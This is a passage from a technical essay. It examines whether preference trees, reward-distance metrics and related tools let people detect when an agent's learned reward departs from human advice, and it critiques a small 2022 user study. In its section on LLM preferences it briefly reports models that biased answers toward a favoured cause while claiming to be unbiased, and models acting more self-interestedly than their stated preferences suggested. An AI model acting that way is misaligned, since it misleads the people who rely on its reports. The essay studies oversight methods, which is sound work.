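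This is a problem for any method that averages over both orders, including that of Mazeika and colleagues. Their partial answer is that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking "A". That is plausible for violations of similar severity, where a model might well have no strong preference. If so, the order of closely ranked violations contains little information.

A forced choice can hide neutrality. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could also answer that two options were equal or that it depends, 48.2% to 100% of their answers about stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. The humanoid's adviser had no neutral option.

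An agent's inconsistent choices may also follow a pattern that a single ranking cannot represent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models and tasks, random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order were held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better. A knockout tournament would still turn such a model's answers into one tree, which would not show the other rankings.

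### Whether the preferences show in behaviour

Extracted preferences predict some kinds of behaviour well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 72 potential donation recipients, then asked the models in separate conversations which recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the comparisons and the advice correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower. But when the models were told that correct answers to reading questions would send money to a recipient, their preferences had small and mixed effects on accuracy, and on longer agentic tasks there was no detectable effect.

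Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They promised seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The models' earlier choices fitted a single ranking well, which predicted 94.4% of held-out answers. Yet judges who did not know which outcome was on offer picked the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. The judges could detect differences in effort, because a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. (The judges were language models too.)

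Values can affect answers in less obvious ways. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates to favour the good cause, and many claimed their answers were unbiased. In another test, models supposed to pick leisure activities at random tended to pick the ones they had said they preferred. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found are small.

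Stated preferences can also be falsely reassuring. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in preference tests with their choices in strategic games. In the games, the models favoured their own payoff more, and showed less concern for others and for the environment, than their answers suggested. A person could therefore find that such a model's answers closely match their own preferences and still be surprised by how it behaves.

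### Whether laypeople have seen the results

Researchers have extracted preferences from dozens of language models, but no known study has shown the resulting rankings to laypeople and asked whether they could spot a value mismatch. Mazeika and colleagues compared one model's preferences with those of a "citizen assembly" and retrained the model to match, but a language model played the citizens, six for each question, using profiles based on US census data.

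Recent studies asked real participants to judge other material. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people saw AI advice whose recommendation or reasoning either fitted or clashed with their values. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 601 people rated how well AI systems in videos and chat transcripts matched their values. *AI and My Values* (2026) had people assess a chatbot's description of their values, not of its own.

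## When a difference between trees is a difference in values

Verma and colleagues expect a "significant deviation" of the agent tree from the human tree to mean that the agent has departed from the person's advice. They don't say how large a deviation is significant, so the person comparing the trees has to judge by eye. That judgement can be wrong because two trees can differ even though the rewards behind them would train the same behaviour, or match even though the rewards would train opposite behaviour.

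### What can differ

Suppose a person prefers the humanoid standing upright to leaning slightly, and leaning slightly to bending double. A reward can order these postures differently, for example by scoring the slight lean above standing upright. It can also have the right order but the wrong strengths of preference. The person may find a slight lean almost as good as standing upright, while the reward scores it almost as low as bending double.

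A reward can even match the person's preferences on every picture in the tree and still favour those postures because of a different feature. If the person cares about a straight back and the reward increases with torso height, the two will match as long as the straightest robots in the sample are also the tallest. They would differ on a robot that keeps its back straight while bending its knees deeply.

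A wrong preference order can stay hidden for a long time if people only watch the agent. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option. A preference tree could reveal this error in advance if the draw pairs B with C.

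People can also name the same value but disagree about what it means. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates a value's grounding, which is what the value means in a given setting, from its weight against other values. Fairness, for instance, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the work.

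In the running example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to this driver and the city route scores better on it.

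Two changes would each reverse that choice. If the weight on efficiency rises from 2 to 3, the totals become −7.4 and −7.5, and the driver chooses the city route. If the weight stays at 2 but the driver measures sustainability in a way that gives the city route −1.5, the totals are −5.1 and −5.4, and the driver also chooses the city route. A tree of routes would show the same reversal in both cases.

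For the humanoid, the distinction affects what would fix the problem. The environment reward defines "staying upright" by torso height, while the person means a straight back. Raising the reward for height from 5 points to 50 would give "staying upright" far more weight, but it wouldn't make the robot straighten its back, because it can get all 50 points while crouching.

### A false alarm from shaping

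Some changes to a reward don't change what the agent should do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy stays the same if a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive factor or adds potential-based shaping (the difference between the potentials of two successive states). They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change can make a different policy best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that potential-based shaping also preserves the order of all the other policies by total reward.

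A preference tree can change all the same. Suppose an agent can reach its destination through A, which earns 1 point in total, or through B, which earns 0. The point for the first route comes on leaving A. A designer now adds shaping with a potential of −1 for A and 0 everywhere else, and doesn't discount later rewards:

| | Through A, before | Through A, after | Through B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
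| Entering | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaving | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still prefer the route through A by the same margin, but a tree that ranks states by the reward for entering them now puts B above A. A person who also prefers the route through A would see B ranked higher and conclude that the agent had rejected that route.

The result depends on whether the software assigns a state the reward for entering it or the reward for leaving it. Verma and colleagues' formula uses the agent's current state and the action it takes there, which corresponds to the reward for leaving. By that measure, A ranks above B, 2 to 0. But if a designer gave A a potential of 2, the agent would earn 2 for entering A and −1 for leaving it. B would then rank higher on leaving, although the route through A would still total 1. Either convention can therefore raise a false alarm.

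This error doesn't explain the humanoid result. The advice reward there depends on a single state, not on a difference between two states, so it can change which policy is best. The error would matter if someone used the same tree method on an agent trained with potential-based shaping.

### A miss from ignoring strength

One reward gives the upright, leaning and bent-double postures 10, 1 and 0 points, and another gives them 10, 9 and 0. Each match has the same winner under both rewards, so any given draw produces the same tree under both.

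Suppose the agent can either hold a steady lean or use an unstable gait that is upright half the time and bent double the other half. The unstable gait earns 5 points on average under both rewards. The steady lean earns 1 point under the first reward and 9 under the second. An agent with the first reward should therefore choose the unstable gait, and an agent with the second should choose the steady lean, but the person could not tell this from the trees.

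Because a tree doesn't show how strong a preference is, it can also make a trivial difference look serious. Suppose four postures have rewards of 8.0, 7.9, 5 and 4, and the draw pairs the first two. The first posture wins the tournament, and the second loses its only match. If the first posture's reward falls by 0.2, the two swap places, and the former winner moves from the top of the tree to the end of a branch. If the agent then settled on the new winner, its owner would lose only 0.1 points per step, measured by the old reward.

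So a tree stays the same under any change to the rewards that keeps the states in the same order, even if it reverses the agent's decisions. A tree can also change under shaping, which doesn't alter any decisions. These two facts are the main objection to the third claim, that differences between trees correspond to differences in values.

Asking people how strongly they prefer one state would help with the misses. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 answer with a number between 0 and 1:

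strength of preference for *x* over *y* = e<sup>score of *x*</sup> / (e<sup>score of *x*</sup> + e<sup>score of *y*</sup>)

If the upright posture scores 10 and the lean scores 9, this gives 0.73. If the lean scores 1 instead, it gives 0.9999. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact strengths determine every score up to a shared constant if a chain of comparisons links all the options. A knockout provides such a chain because each loser is linked to the state that beat it. Seven exact answers about eight states would therefore recover all the differences in score, whereas seven plain choices leave 315 possible orderings.

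People can't supply exact strengths. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. They suggest that in practice people could rate each option on a scale, and software would approximate the strengths from those ratings. Even rough ratings would distinguish a lean that is nearly perfect from one that is nearly worthless.

### Means, ends and side effects

In the humanoid study, the person who gave the advice also decided which postures in the trees counted as bent or straight. The environment reward doesn't use these categories, so if bent postures score well under it, that is because of something else about the robot in those pictures.

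Bending may help the simulated robot to walk, in which case the posture is a means to speed. Or the bent robots in the sample may have been moving when the software recorded them, while the straight ones were standing still. The shaped reward would favour bent postures for their own sake only if training had reversed the advice by giving it a negative weight.

The difference would affect the robot's behaviour if it could walk equally fast with a straight back. A reward that depends only on speed would score the two gaits equally, so a small bonus for posture could lead the robot to choose the straight-backed gait the person wants. A reward with a negative weight on the advice would still score the bent gait higher.

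Pairs of states that differ only in posture would separate these cases. Suppose an upright robot and a crouching one both move at 1.2 metres per second and each earn an environment reward of 6.5. Suppose also that the advice reward depends only on posture and is 1 for upright and 0 for crouching. With a weight of 1 on the advice, the upright robot scores 7.5 and the crouching one 6.5. With a weight of 0, both score 6.5. With a weight of −1, the upright robot scores 5.5 and the crouching one 6.5. In the previous section's example, where the crouching robot was moving and the upright one stood still, the crouching robot scored higher under all three weights.

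The software can construct such pairs because it controls the simulation. But the weights come from a learned function, and its output for an upright robot at full walking speed may be unreliable if the agent never walked that way in training. The pictures would also need a label for speed.

So the agent tree is good evidence that the reward departs from the advice, but weaker evidence that the agent prefers bent postures. The bent postures in the pictures may be a side effect of walking rather than the goal.

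### The same picture, understood differently

A person and an agent can also want the same thing but describe the situation differently. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what the lane is for might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle, when the better explanation is that the person hasn't noticed the lane.

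They illustrate the point with Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in an enclosed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through unlocked buildings. If she doesn't know they are unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who overlooks her mistake concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues simulated such cases in three small mazes. One program inferred only what the walker wanted, and another also inferred whether the walker knew about the shortcuts. When a walker didn't know about the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes, the first program inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the second inferred the right one.

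They also derived a limit on how much worse an agent can perform if it learns from someone without accounting for that person's misunderstanding of the task. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, the size of the misunderstanding, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The last term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Even a small misunderstanding could therefore greatly reduce performance in tasks where distant rewards matter, though the formula gives only the worst case.

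The humanoid's adviser could make a similar mistake. Because the pictures don't show speed, the adviser might take a stable stride for the start of a fall and choose the other picture. The agent's reward accounts for speed and is higher for the stride. The trees then differ, even though the adviser wants the robot to stay on its feet and the reward is higher when it does. Telling the adviser that the agent had rejected their advice would be misleading, and a short video clip would probably correct the mistake.

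People can allow for such misunderstandings when they have the evidence. Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the simulated walkers' routes and asked whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal it preferred. Their answers about goals were much closer to those of the program that considered both questions. But those participants watched whole routes through several mazes. A preference tree contains only the states and the results of the matches, so a reader has much less evidence.

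### Measuring the difference instead

Researchers have developed several ways of comparing rewards by calculation, which try to ignore differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues introduced one in 2020 called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by adjusting both rewards to remove any potential-based shaping:

adjusted reward for moving from *s* to *s′* = reward for the move + γ × (average reward for leaving *s′*) − (average reward for leaving *s*) − γ × (average of all rewards)

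In the example with two routes, the potential of −1 made every move into A pay 1 point less and every move out of it pay 1 point more. The averages shift by matching amounts, and the adjustment cancels the shaping exactly. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. For the two routes, the distance between the original and the shaped reward is 0, so there is no false alarm. The rewards of 10, 1, 0 and 10, 9, 0 gave identical trees, but their correlation is 0.65 and their distance is 0.42. These two figures assume that the agent collects each reward on entering the state and that all moves count equally.

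Gleave and colleagues give another case in which the distance reveals a difference that an observer would miss by watching the agent. They designed two rewards for a small grid that produce the same best route as long as every move succeeds. The distance between them is 0.27 because one heavily penalises falling off a cliff. On a slippery floor, that reward would make a safer detour worthwhile.

The result still depends on which moves the software samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when an agent moving at random supplied the sample, and almost zero when an expert did. It rose to 0.397 with a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 by the true reward, compared with −5 for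 agents trained on the true reward itself. A preference tree also can't reveal a disagreement about a posture that nobody sampled. Similarly, if every bent robot in a sample is moving, EPIC can't distinguish a reward for bending from a reward for speed.

Sampling is a particular problem in large tasks. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages become distorted when most moves are missing from the sample, and Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a modified distance to reduce this.

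Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, offer a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards put all possible policies in the same order. It therefore also ignores how a reward varies among the chance outcomes of one action if the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 give the same expected total as rewards of 1 and 1. A small distance also guarantees that the worst possible regret (the loss, measured by one reward, from choosing policies according to the other) is small, and a large distance guarantees that it isn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC doesn't provide these guarantees for regret as they define it.

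They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance tracked regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. But in a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, which is closer to the humanoid, they estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, when the true distance was 0. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.7. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, so they are useful for comparing several agents, but someone who saw only the 0.9 could not tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

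EPIC and STARC can compare an agent's reward with a person's values only if those values are given as a complete reward function, and someone who prefers an upright robot doesn't have one. The advice reward could be used instead, but it would include any mistakes in the tree and its formulas. Comparing the shaped reward with the environment reward would be more useful, because the software has both. A distance of zero would show that the advice hadn't changed which policy is best.

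The trajectory alignment coefficient avoids the need for a complete reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's choices between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, with the choices that a reward implies:

coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

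In their example, a reward gives a self-driving car 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% earns 4 points on average, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's ranking on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

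Without the risky style, the two rankings would agree on all three remaining pairs, and the coefficient would be 1. Like a preference tree, the coefficient uses only the order of the options, so it shows a mismatch in the strength of preferences only if the comparisons include a suitable gamble. This reward would favour staying parked only if the penalty for a crash exceeded 90 points, but a tree of the three plain outcomes would look the same whether the penalty was 50 or 100.

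The coefficient could quantify Verma and colleagues' "significant deviation" with little effort. In the four-posture example, the person preferred *a* to *b*, *c* to *d* and *a* to *c*. If each posture counts as a very short trajectory, the coefficients for the weights of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the previous section are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. With three comparisons and no ties, the coefficient can take only these four values, so a useful score would need more comparisons. In a simple grid game about finding food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. Nobody knows whether so few would be enough for a humanoid.

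Still pictures also fail to meet a condition for the coefficient to be unaffected by shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or distribution of states. Shaping lowers the total reward from a starting state by that state's potential, so the effect cancels only if both totals change by the same amount. Two different postures have different potentials, so the false alarm returns. Short clips would avoid the false alarm if the two clips in each pair had the same starting posture, final posture and length.

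Other researchers already use the coefficient to check rewards. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use it to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before spending computing time on training. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), five methods learned rewards for making a simulated humanoid stand. Their coefficients against the environment reward ranged from −0.01 to 0.63, so even on a task that is simple to describe, a learned reward can rank behaviour quite differently from the reward it is meant to reproduce. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave the coefficient to practitioners while they adjusted a reward by hand.

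Any of these measures could warn someone without technical training that two sets of preferences differ. None would show how they differ, because a single number contains no information about posture or speed. The coefficient has an advantage because the software can list the pairs that lowered it. Showing the person those pairs, preferably as clips with the robot's speed marked, would direct attention to the disagreements. The person would still have to work out what the favoured clips have in common.

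## What the 20-person study of preference trees showed

In 2022, Verma and colleagues showed 20 participants the human tree and the agent tree from the bad-advice case, in which the adviser wanted the robot to stand upright. The published figure marks bent postures in red and straight ones in green, but the participants saw the trees without these highlights, so they had to judge the postures from the pictures.

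The researchers asked whether the two trees conveyed different preferences, and all 20 participants said yes. They then told participants that the first tree expressed a preference for a straight posture, and asked whether they believed the second expressed a preference for a "bent posture". Seventeen participants (85%) said it did. Verma and colleagues conclude that preference trees help people notice that an agent has deviated from advice and describe how it deviated.

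The paper describes the study in a single paragraph. It doesn't report who the participants were, how the researchers recruited them, or whether they could answer "I can't tell". The participants may have been robotics students, whose answers would reveal little about people without technical training, so the study cannot establish the sixth claim by itself. A 2024 CV of the first author, Verma, mentions a template he built for running studies on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supply paid online participants, but doesn't say whether he used it for this study.

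Such brevity is normal for a workshop paper. Verma and colleagues presented the work at RL-CONFORM (2022), a workshop at a robotics conference in Kyoto, and at the NeurIPS workshop. The RL-CONFORM organisers asked for abstracts of two to four pages, welcomed preliminary work and published no formal proceedings. Several of Verma's other workshop papers later became conference papers, but his CV lists this one only as a workshop paper. There is no known fuller version, replication or follow-up, although the doctoral dissertation he expected to finish in late 2024 may contain more detail.

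### How precise the percentages are

With only 20 participants, the true rates could be well below the reported ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 runs from about 83% to 100%. If the true rate were 83%, 20 people in a row would still give the same answer about 2.5% of the time. The result is compatible with one person in six failing to see the difference.

For 17 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. At the lower end, nearly four people in ten would not agree that the agent tree favours bent postures. If everyone had tossed a coin, 17 or more would have said yes only about 0.1% of the time, so random guessing is an unlikely explanation. But a coin toss is a poor model of people who don't understand a question, because they may still lean towards one answer.

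These intervals allow only for chance in who took part. They are valid only if the participants resemble a random sample of the people we care about, which nobody can check without knowing where the participants came from. All 20 also judged the same pair of trees, and a pair with less obvious postures or a smaller disagreement might have produced very different answers.

### Hits without false alarms

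A larger problem is that the researchers report no answers about a pair of trees with matching preferences. Without them, the result can't distinguish someone who understood the trees perfectly from someone who called every pair different, since both would score 100% on the question the researchers asked.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) illustrates the same problem with a memory test. A person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and is asked whether each one was on the list. Someone who remembers none of them can still get a perfect score by saying "yes" every time. If the researcher mixes in 25 new faces, the same strategy scores 50%. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and calculate an accuracy score.

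Verma and colleagues could also have asked participants about their good-advice case, where the human and agent trees were identical. This second item would have identified anyone who answered "different" automatically. It would have been an easy test, though, because a reader can match identical trees picture by picture without understanding what they mean.

The same shortcut works for the mismatched pair. A person can say that the trees convey different preferences just by seeing that the pictures are in different places. That answer happens to be right here, but as the previous section showed, trees can also differ when the rewards behind them would train the same behaviour. In that case, the same person would raise a false alarm.

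Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they report a difference. It assumes that each pair of trees gives a reader an impression of mismatch, which may be weak or strong, and that the reader reports a mismatch when the impression passes some threshold. The standard measure of the reader's ability, called sensitivity, is:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

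Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes about 1.04 and 15% becomes about −1.04. This *z* is unrelated to the weight on the advice. A *d*′ of zero means the reader cannot distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones.

In another of Wixted's examples, one person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. A second person recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 50% of the new ones. Both have a *d*′ of about 2. The second person has a higher hit rate because they need less evidence before saying yes, not because they remember faces better.

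Suppose that people reading preference trees report a mismatch in 85% of mismatched pairs, borrowing the figure from the question about posture. Their *d*′ is about 2.1 if they also report a mismatch in 15% of matching pairs, but zero if they report one in 85% of matching pairs. The 2022 results are equally compatible with both rates.

The perfect score doesn't help either. The formula has no finite value for a hit rate of 100%, so researchers often subtract half an answer, which turns 20 out of 20 into 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5%. With a false alarm rate of 15%, *d*′ would then be about 3.0. With a false alarm rate of 97.5%, it would again be zero. (Both calculations treat the 20 participants as if they were one reader, because each of them judged only one pair.)

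Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. The theory also suits preference trees, because a person who uses them to check agents has to decide which agents to accept and which to question.

### When mismatches are rare

Even readers with good sensitivity can raise mostly false alarms when mismatches are rare. If 100 of 2,000 agents had a reward that differed from their adviser's wishes, readers with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 15% would flag 85 of those 100 and 285 of the other 1,900. Only 85 of the 370 alarms, or about 23%, would be real.

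The table keeps the hit rate at 85% and varies the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | *d*′ | Real alarms if 1 agent in 20 is mismatched | Real alarms if 1 in 2 is mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 47% | 94% |
| 15% | 2.1 | 23% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 8% | 63% |
| 85% | 0 | 5% | 50% |

In the last row, an alarm is worthless, because flagged agents are no more likely to be mismatched than agents picked at random. In the second row, an alarm raises the chance of a mismatch from 5% to 23%, which may justify a closer look at the agent but not immediate retraining. A reader's "no difference" would be more useful in that case, because only 15 of the 1,630 agents that readers passed, or about 0.9%, would be mismatched.

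Nobody knows how common mismatches are among agents that learn from advice. They should be more common where the advice conflicts with the task, as it did for the humanoid, and where the training method can discard the advice. A person who has good reason to suspect a mismatch can therefore trust an alarm more than someone who routinely checks every agent.

### A question that contains its answer

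The question about posture comes closer to testing whether people understood the trees, because they can't answer it just by seeing that the pictures are in different places. But the researchers gave away most of the answer by telling participants that the first tree favoured straight postures and then proposing "bent" for the second. Anyone who noticed a difference between the trees could infer that the second favoured the opposite of straight, without examining the robots.

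Some participants may also have agreed because agreeing is easier. Researchers have measured a related tendency, affirmation bias, in people who check other kinds of explanation. Suppose ten of the 20 could read the trees perfectly, and the other ten couldn't read them at all but said yes 70% of the time. We would then expect 10 + 7 = 17 people to say yes, which is the number who did.

Asking half of the participants whether the second tree preferred a *straight* posture would have been an easy way to check for this. In the example, everyone who could read the trees would say no and 70% of the others would say yes, so 35% of those asked would wrongly agree. With an 85% yes rate for the correct description and 35% for the incorrect one, *d*′ would be about 1.4. If everyone had read the trees well, almost nobody would have accepted the incorrect description.

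A recent experiment supports the concern that a suggested answer can change people's judgements without improving them. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 UK participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some of this second group also got an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

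Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than the people who worked alone. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the people who worked alone. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

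The largest shift in the threshold was 0.34 standard deviations, in the group that received a recommendation with an explanation. For readers with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 15%, the same shift would raise hits to about 92% and false alarms to about 24%. A researcher who recorded only the hits would conclude that the recommendation had helped, although the readers' sensitivity had not changed.

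Word puzzles are very different from pictures of robots, and a recommendation from an AI system isn't the same as a leading question from a researcher. So we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 17 would, without the prompt, have described the agent tree as favouring bent postures. But it does show why we can't treat 85% as a measure of how many people can characterise a mismatch. Verma and colleagues asked people only to accept or reject a description, not to supply one.

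If the same 20 people answered both questions, as the paper implies, the three who did not agree with the proposed description had still seen that the trees differed. They may have found the pictures ambiguous or thought that the favoured postures had something else in common, and asking an open question would have shown which.

### What counts in the study's favour

The results still provide some support for preference trees. The method could have failed much earlier if people had found two diagrams full of small robot pictures unreadable, or had seen no relation between a state's position and a preference. Verma and colleagues would have had a serious problem if only half the participants had said that the trees differed, but more than half did.

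There are also good reasons to expect the task to be manageable. Each point in the tree is a picture, so a reader doesn't need to know code, formulas or logical notation. Both trees contain the same states, and the reader can compare them side by side without remembering anything. The main rule, that the winner is at the top, is familiar from sports. A person who looks only at the top few pictures in each tree could learn something useful if one set is clearly upright and the other clearly bent.

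The trees were also real outputs of the method. The agent tree came from a trained humanoid's reward, whereas many studies of explanations use examples that researchers made by hand to be clear. Removing the coloured highlights was also sensible, because participants could otherwise have answered both questions by comparing colours.

The study makes it plausible that people like the participants can notice a large, visible difference between two trees. We know less about whether they can describe such a difference unaided or tell it from a harmless one.

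### A test that would settle more

A better experiment would show each participant many pairs of trees, some matched and some mismatched, in random order. Some matched pairs should look different at first sight, for example because the agent's tree swaps two postures that the person finds almost equally good. The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss, by the person's own standards, counts as a mismatch.

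Twenty pairs per person would be realistic, since Benk and Miller's participants made 20 judgements each and half of them finished the session within 35 minutes. The number of judgements matters because small errors in the estimated false alarm rate have large effects when mismatches are rare. If the true rate is 15%, 20 independent judgements of matched pairs would give an estimate within about 16 percentage points of it, and 200 would give one within about 5. Judgements by one person aren't independent, so the researchers should recruit more people rather than ask each person more questions.

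Participants should also judge trees meant to express their own preferences. In the 2022 study, they read a tree that expressed someone else's preferences, which the researchers described in a sentence. Real advisers know what they wanted, which might make a mismatch easier to spot, but they may also hope that their advice worked and overlook signs that it did not.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a precedent for using people's own standards. In that study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent in a simulated orchard behaved "respectfully" in their own view. The agent earned rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The researchers also asked participants how familiar they were with reinforcement learning, and more than half were unfamiliar or very unfamiliar. A study of preference trees needs at least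 that much information about its participants, and preferably their training in programming and logic as well.

Researchers would not have to train a new agent for each person. They could build the human tree from the person's choices, then calculate the shaped reward with weights they choose, as in the four-posture example. This would let them create small mismatches as well as complete reversals, and measure how large a difference has to be before people notice it.

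Participants should describe any difference in their own words before seeing a suggested answer. People who don't know which pair a description belongs to could then score it, accepting "crouching" or "bent knees" as well as "bent". Some mismatches should involve features that are harder to name than a bent back, such as an arm held out for balance.

Larger trees would make the test more realistic. But a reader comparing two 32-state trees would have 64 pictures to look at, and might look only at the top or give up on finding a pattern. Verma and colleagues described their first results with more diverse states as very promising but gave no figures. They also planned to test other tasks, kinds of advice and learning methods. Each of these changes could make the trees easier or harder to read, so the 2022 percentages may not apply to the new trees.

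Finally, some participants should see no trees. The method is meant to correct a false belief that the agent followed the advice, but Verma and colleagues do not report asking participants what they believed before they saw the trees. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch a video of the trained robot, read the trees, or do both, and ask all of them whether the advice had worked.

Researchers have made broadly similar comparisons with other explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people through Prolific and randomly assigned 37 to receive explanations of an agent's failures and 33 to receive none. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked 13 people to find out what triggered a change in a faulty agent's behaviour, eight using an interactive tool and five watching highlight videos. All 13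 had some knowledge of computer science, and the groups were too small for a precise comparison.

For the humanoid, the video might well work better than the trees, because a robot that walks with a bent back is easy to recognise. The trees would be more likely to work better early in training, before the robot can walk, or when the reward is wrong in situations that the video doesn't include.

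## Trees that state a reward rule, and whether people can check them

A reward tree names the features that determine the reward, so readers don't have to work out what the favoured pictures have in common, as they do with a preference tree. Each branching point tests one feature of the state, such as whether the torso is above 1.2 metres, and each leaf gives a reward. To find a state's reward, a person starts at the top and follows the test results down to a leaf.

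A reward tree contains rules, whereas a preference tree contains only the states that took part in the tournament. Even a reward tree with three leaves therefore assigns a reward to every state the robot could be in. An agent can also train directly on the numbers in a reward tree, in which case the tree is the reward itself. The humanoid's agent tree, by contrast, was a summary of a shaped reward. Someone who correctly reads a reward tree that an agent was trained on knows exactly what the agent is rewarded for, but still doesn't know what it will do.

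### From choices to a tree

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned reward trees from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. A person watches two clips side by side and indicates how likely it is that one is better than the other. Giving about 600 answers takes roughly an hour.

The software first estimates a score for each clip's overall quality. It chooses the scores whose differences best fit the answers, using a normal curve to convert between differences and answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did for language models.

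The software then has to turn scores for whole clips into rewards for single moments. It has no way of knowing which moments the person liked, so it spreads each clip's score evenly over its time steps. The reward at a leaf is the average share of the steps that end up there:

reward at a leaf = sum over clips of (steps the clip spends in the leaf × score of the clip / length of the clip) / total steps in the leaf

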